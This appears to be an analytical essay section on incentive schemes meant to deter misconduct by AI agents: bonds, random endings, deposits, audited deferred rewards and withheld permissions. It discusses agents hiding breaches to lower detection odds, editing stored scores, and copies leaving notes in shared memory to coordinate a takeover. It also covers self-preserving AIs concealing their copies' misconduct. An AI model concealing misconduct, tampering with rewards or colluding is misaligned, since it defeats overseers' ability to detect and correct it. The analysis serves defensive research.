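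### Counting the bond in the score

A developer can also subtract any forfeiture from the score it uses in training. The trading agent that works on one-hour tasks, for example, has an 80% chance of losing its bond the next morning if it commits a $100 fraud. If the developer waits until morning to score the task and deducts the $200 bond if it is forfeited, fraud lowers the score by $60 on average. If one task in 1,000 offers the chance, a version of the model that commits the fraud scores an average of 6 cents a task less than one that doesn't. Training then slightly favours the honest version, but each update has to wait until the developer knows whether the bond was lost.

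Merely telling an agent about its bond may achieve little. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) sets three conditions for an incentive to work on a long-running agent: the agent must be able to observe the incentive when deciding, the incentive must depend on verified results, and it must change the agent's options or payoff. Su ran 60 tasks with two language models and found that motivational wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often they succeeded, though the experiment did not measure honesty.

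A model that already seeks reward may respond more strongly to what it believes about its score. In the promise-breaking experiment with OpenAI's o3, the late version became far more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, while the opposite belief hardly changed its behaviour. But Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents they used to teach these beliefs also made the model more honest by drawing attention to honesty.

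The main risk is that the agent learns to avoid getting caught. Suppose it can cut its chance of detection from 80% to 40% with effort that it counts as a $20 cost. A $125 bond is just enough to deter it from an open $100 theft. But a hidden theft costs it only $50 in expected forfeiture and $20 in effort, which leaves an expected profit of $30. The bond has to rise to $200 to deter both. A larger bond also makes hiding more valuable, so an agent that still has some reason to steal will put more effort into concealment.

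*"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* predicts that almost every reward function in the research literature would eventually produce an AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to misbehave. The essay is mainly about a hypothetical brain-like AI, and it extends the argument to language models only if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. Still, any agent that can influence its own chance of detection can lower its expected penalty by hiding misconduct. Redwood Research suggests keeping some high-quality checks out of training and using them only for testing. A developer could then see whether misconduct had fallen or had merely become harder to find, but those checks would no longer deter misconduct during training.

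### An end the agent cannot foresee

An operator can use random endings to keep the required bond from rising towards the close. Let D be the average delay before detection and T the average time left, with both the detection and the ending equally likely at any moment. The bond must then satisfy

B ≥ (G/p)(1 + D/T).

With p = 0.8 and D = 10 days, the bond falls from 3.75G when T is 5 days to 1.67G when T is 30 days and about 1.4G when T is 100 days.

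This uncertainty leaves some work unfinished. To keep T at five days, an operator would have to stop about 18% of the remaining jobs every day, however close they were to completion. A promise that no job will last more than 30 days would undermine the design, because an agent still working on day 30 would know that its job was about to end. An agent may also recognise the end from the state of its work. The operator can make this harder by sometimes giving the agent more to do after it delivers.

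If an agent's jobs overlap, each bond can settle while the agent still has other work to do, so no job has to stop early. Suppose an agent starts a 30-day job every ten days, and each bond settles ten days after its job ends. Whenever a bond settles, another job still has at least ten days to run. This helps only if the agent counts all its jobs together. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so jobs with separate rewards are separate episodes even if they run at the same time.

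Sharing one reward across the jobs lengthens the episode, which also gives the agent more time for an ambitious scheme. To prevent such schemes, Redwood Research suggests the opposite policy of dividing large projects into small tasks for agents that each care only about their own part.

### A stake that outlives the task

An agent could instead keep the same name, record and deposit from one job to the next, so that a breach would put at risk everything it expected to earn later. But a good record also attracts more business, which gives the agent more to steal. Gatta and colleagues work out when an agent gains more by robbing its clients and starting again under a new name.

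In dollar terms, their standard example is an agent whose reputation can bring it up to $1,000 of business per period. It earns 6% of this in fees and could steal 70%. Coming back under a new name costs $50. Suppose the agent multiplies the value of income by 0.9 for each period of delay, and reputations build so slowly that a new name would bring in only $10 of business per period. When the agent has the full $1,000 of business, staying honest earns it $60 a period, which it values at $600 in total. Stealing earns it $700, minus $50 for the new name, plus about $5 in later fees. The total is about $655, so it steals.

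The same agent would stay honest if it handled less than about $446 a period, since the cost of a new name would then exceed the advantage of stealing. A better reputation therefore makes it less trustworthy. If it were more patient and multiplied later income by 0.95, the fees at the top would be worth $1,200 and it would not steal at any level of business.

Even the less patient agent would stay honest if the cost of a new name rose to about $106, or if the agent had to post a deposit equal to 20% of the business it handled. If locking up money costs 3% of the deposit each period, honesty at the top is worth $540 and theft about $455. However, Gatta and colleagues find that a larger deposit gives honest agents less reason to invest in the quality of their work, so they recommend the smallest deposit that prevents theft.

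The name also has to be hard to transfer. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* proposes registering each agent with a digital fingerprint of its weights, so that any change to the weights cancels its certification. That would stop an operator from putting a different model behind a trusted name. The operator could still register a new agent, but the audits required at registration would make this more expensive.

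A lasting account does not help if each instance of the model cares only about itself. An instance that counts only the current period compares $700 from theft with $60 in fees, even if the account's name is valuable to its successors. To deter it, the deposit would have to be about $660 and be forfeited within that period. Su assumes that designers can make an agent more patient by preserving its memory and identity, but an agent could remember past jobs without caring about future ones.

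A lasting identity suits an agent that wants to remain in use. Redwood Research describes a possible AI of this kind that would give up reward now to stay in use. The threat of withdrawal could deter it even if it had no interest in money. But it would have a reason to hide its own misconduct and that of its copies, since exposing one copy might lead the developer to withdraw them all.

### Reward that comes with the audit

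A developer that cannot check work in time can keep a full record of it and decide the reward later. It can give a provisional score when the task ends and correct that score after the audit. Training and the agent's next task can go ahead in the meantime.

If an agent wants the highest final reward for its actions in an episode, a correction a year later still counts, because it changes that reward. The same correction comes too late for an agent that wants reward before midnight. Redwood Research expects many reward-seeking AIs to ignore what happens years later, because their success in training depended only on more immediate results. Regular corrections in training could make a model care about later ones, but they might also teach it to plan further ahead in general.

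An agent that values its final reward gains an incentive to change the records of its scores. It could accept a low score today and raise it later by taking control of the computers that store it. The developer therefore needs to protect the records for as long as the scores can change.

Outsiders can also promise later rewards. An ambitious copy of the model could leave a note in shared memory offering to reward any copy that helped it take over. Redwood Research thinks the promise would be credible if a takeover looked feasible, because the winner could so easily reward its helpers. An AI might also expect such a reward without any message. If it thought a rival was more likely than its developer to end up controlling the records, it would have little reason to act on the developer's promise.

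One possible defence is to train several copies of an AI in situations that look identical but have reward functions written by different people. The developer would then release only the copy trained on its own rewards, in the hope that this copy had learned to respond only to the developer's incentives. The developer could also satisfy the AI's easily met wants in advance, which would leave a rival with less to offer.

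### Holding back what the task needs

An agent that only wants to finish a task may never care about money, but it usually needs processor time, memory, tools or permissions. An operator can release these in portions and stop after a breach. The agent then immediately loses something its goal requires.

Su's experiment gives a rough idea of how much the threat of losing resources could matter. Allocating more resources where they were needed raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. An agent that valued success at 1 would therefore lose 0.4 in expected value if those resources were taken away. If it had a 50% chance of being caught in time, the threat would deter it from pursuing any prize worth up to 0.2. But the experiment did not test such a threat, and an agent with an easier task would have less to lose.

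*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* describes how permissions could work as a stake of this kind. Agents face random audits, which become more likely the longer an agent goes without one and are more frequent for agents with wider permissions. An agent that fails an audit immediately drops to the permission level its new results justify. Permissions also shrink gradually unless the agent passes new tests. The proposal is theoretical. Its audits test how robustly an agent follows constraints, so an operator would have to add checks for the misconduct it wanted to deter.

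Cutting off resources also hurts the operator, because an abandoned job is lost, while a forfeited bond can compensate someone. If a job worth $500 to the operator is nearly complete, the agent may doubt that the operator will stop it. An automatic rule makes the threat more believable but makes mistakes more expensive. With a 5% error rate, it would stop one honest job in 20.

The threat of forfeiture stops working once the agent has everything it needs, and cheating can get it there sooner. An agent that steals the answers to a benchmark no longer needs the processor time it would have spent working them out. The operator should therefore hold back the step that completes the task, such as permission to submit the answers, until it has checked how the agent got them. This fails if the agent can submit them another way or if the check misses the theft.

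The table matches each remedy to the goals on which it can work.

| Remedy | Can deter an agent that wants | Unlikely to deter an agent that |
|---|---|---|
| Settle before the task closes | More money by the end of the task | Already has enough money |
| Count the bond in the score | A high score on the current task | Can hide the breach until the score is final |
| Random endings | As much money or reward as possible before an end it cannot predict | Can tell when the end is near |
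| Overlapping tasks | A high combined result from all its current tasks | Counts each task separately |
| Lasting name and deposit | Income over many tasks, or to remain in use | Cares only about its own instance, or can cheaply start again |
| Reward assigned after an audit | Reward for its actions, whenever it arrives | Ignores later reward, or expects a rival to control it |
| Withhold resources or permissions | To complete a task that it has not yet finished | Has finished, or can get what it needs elsewhere |
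| Deferred wages or a pension | Money well into the future | Has an objective that ends with the task |
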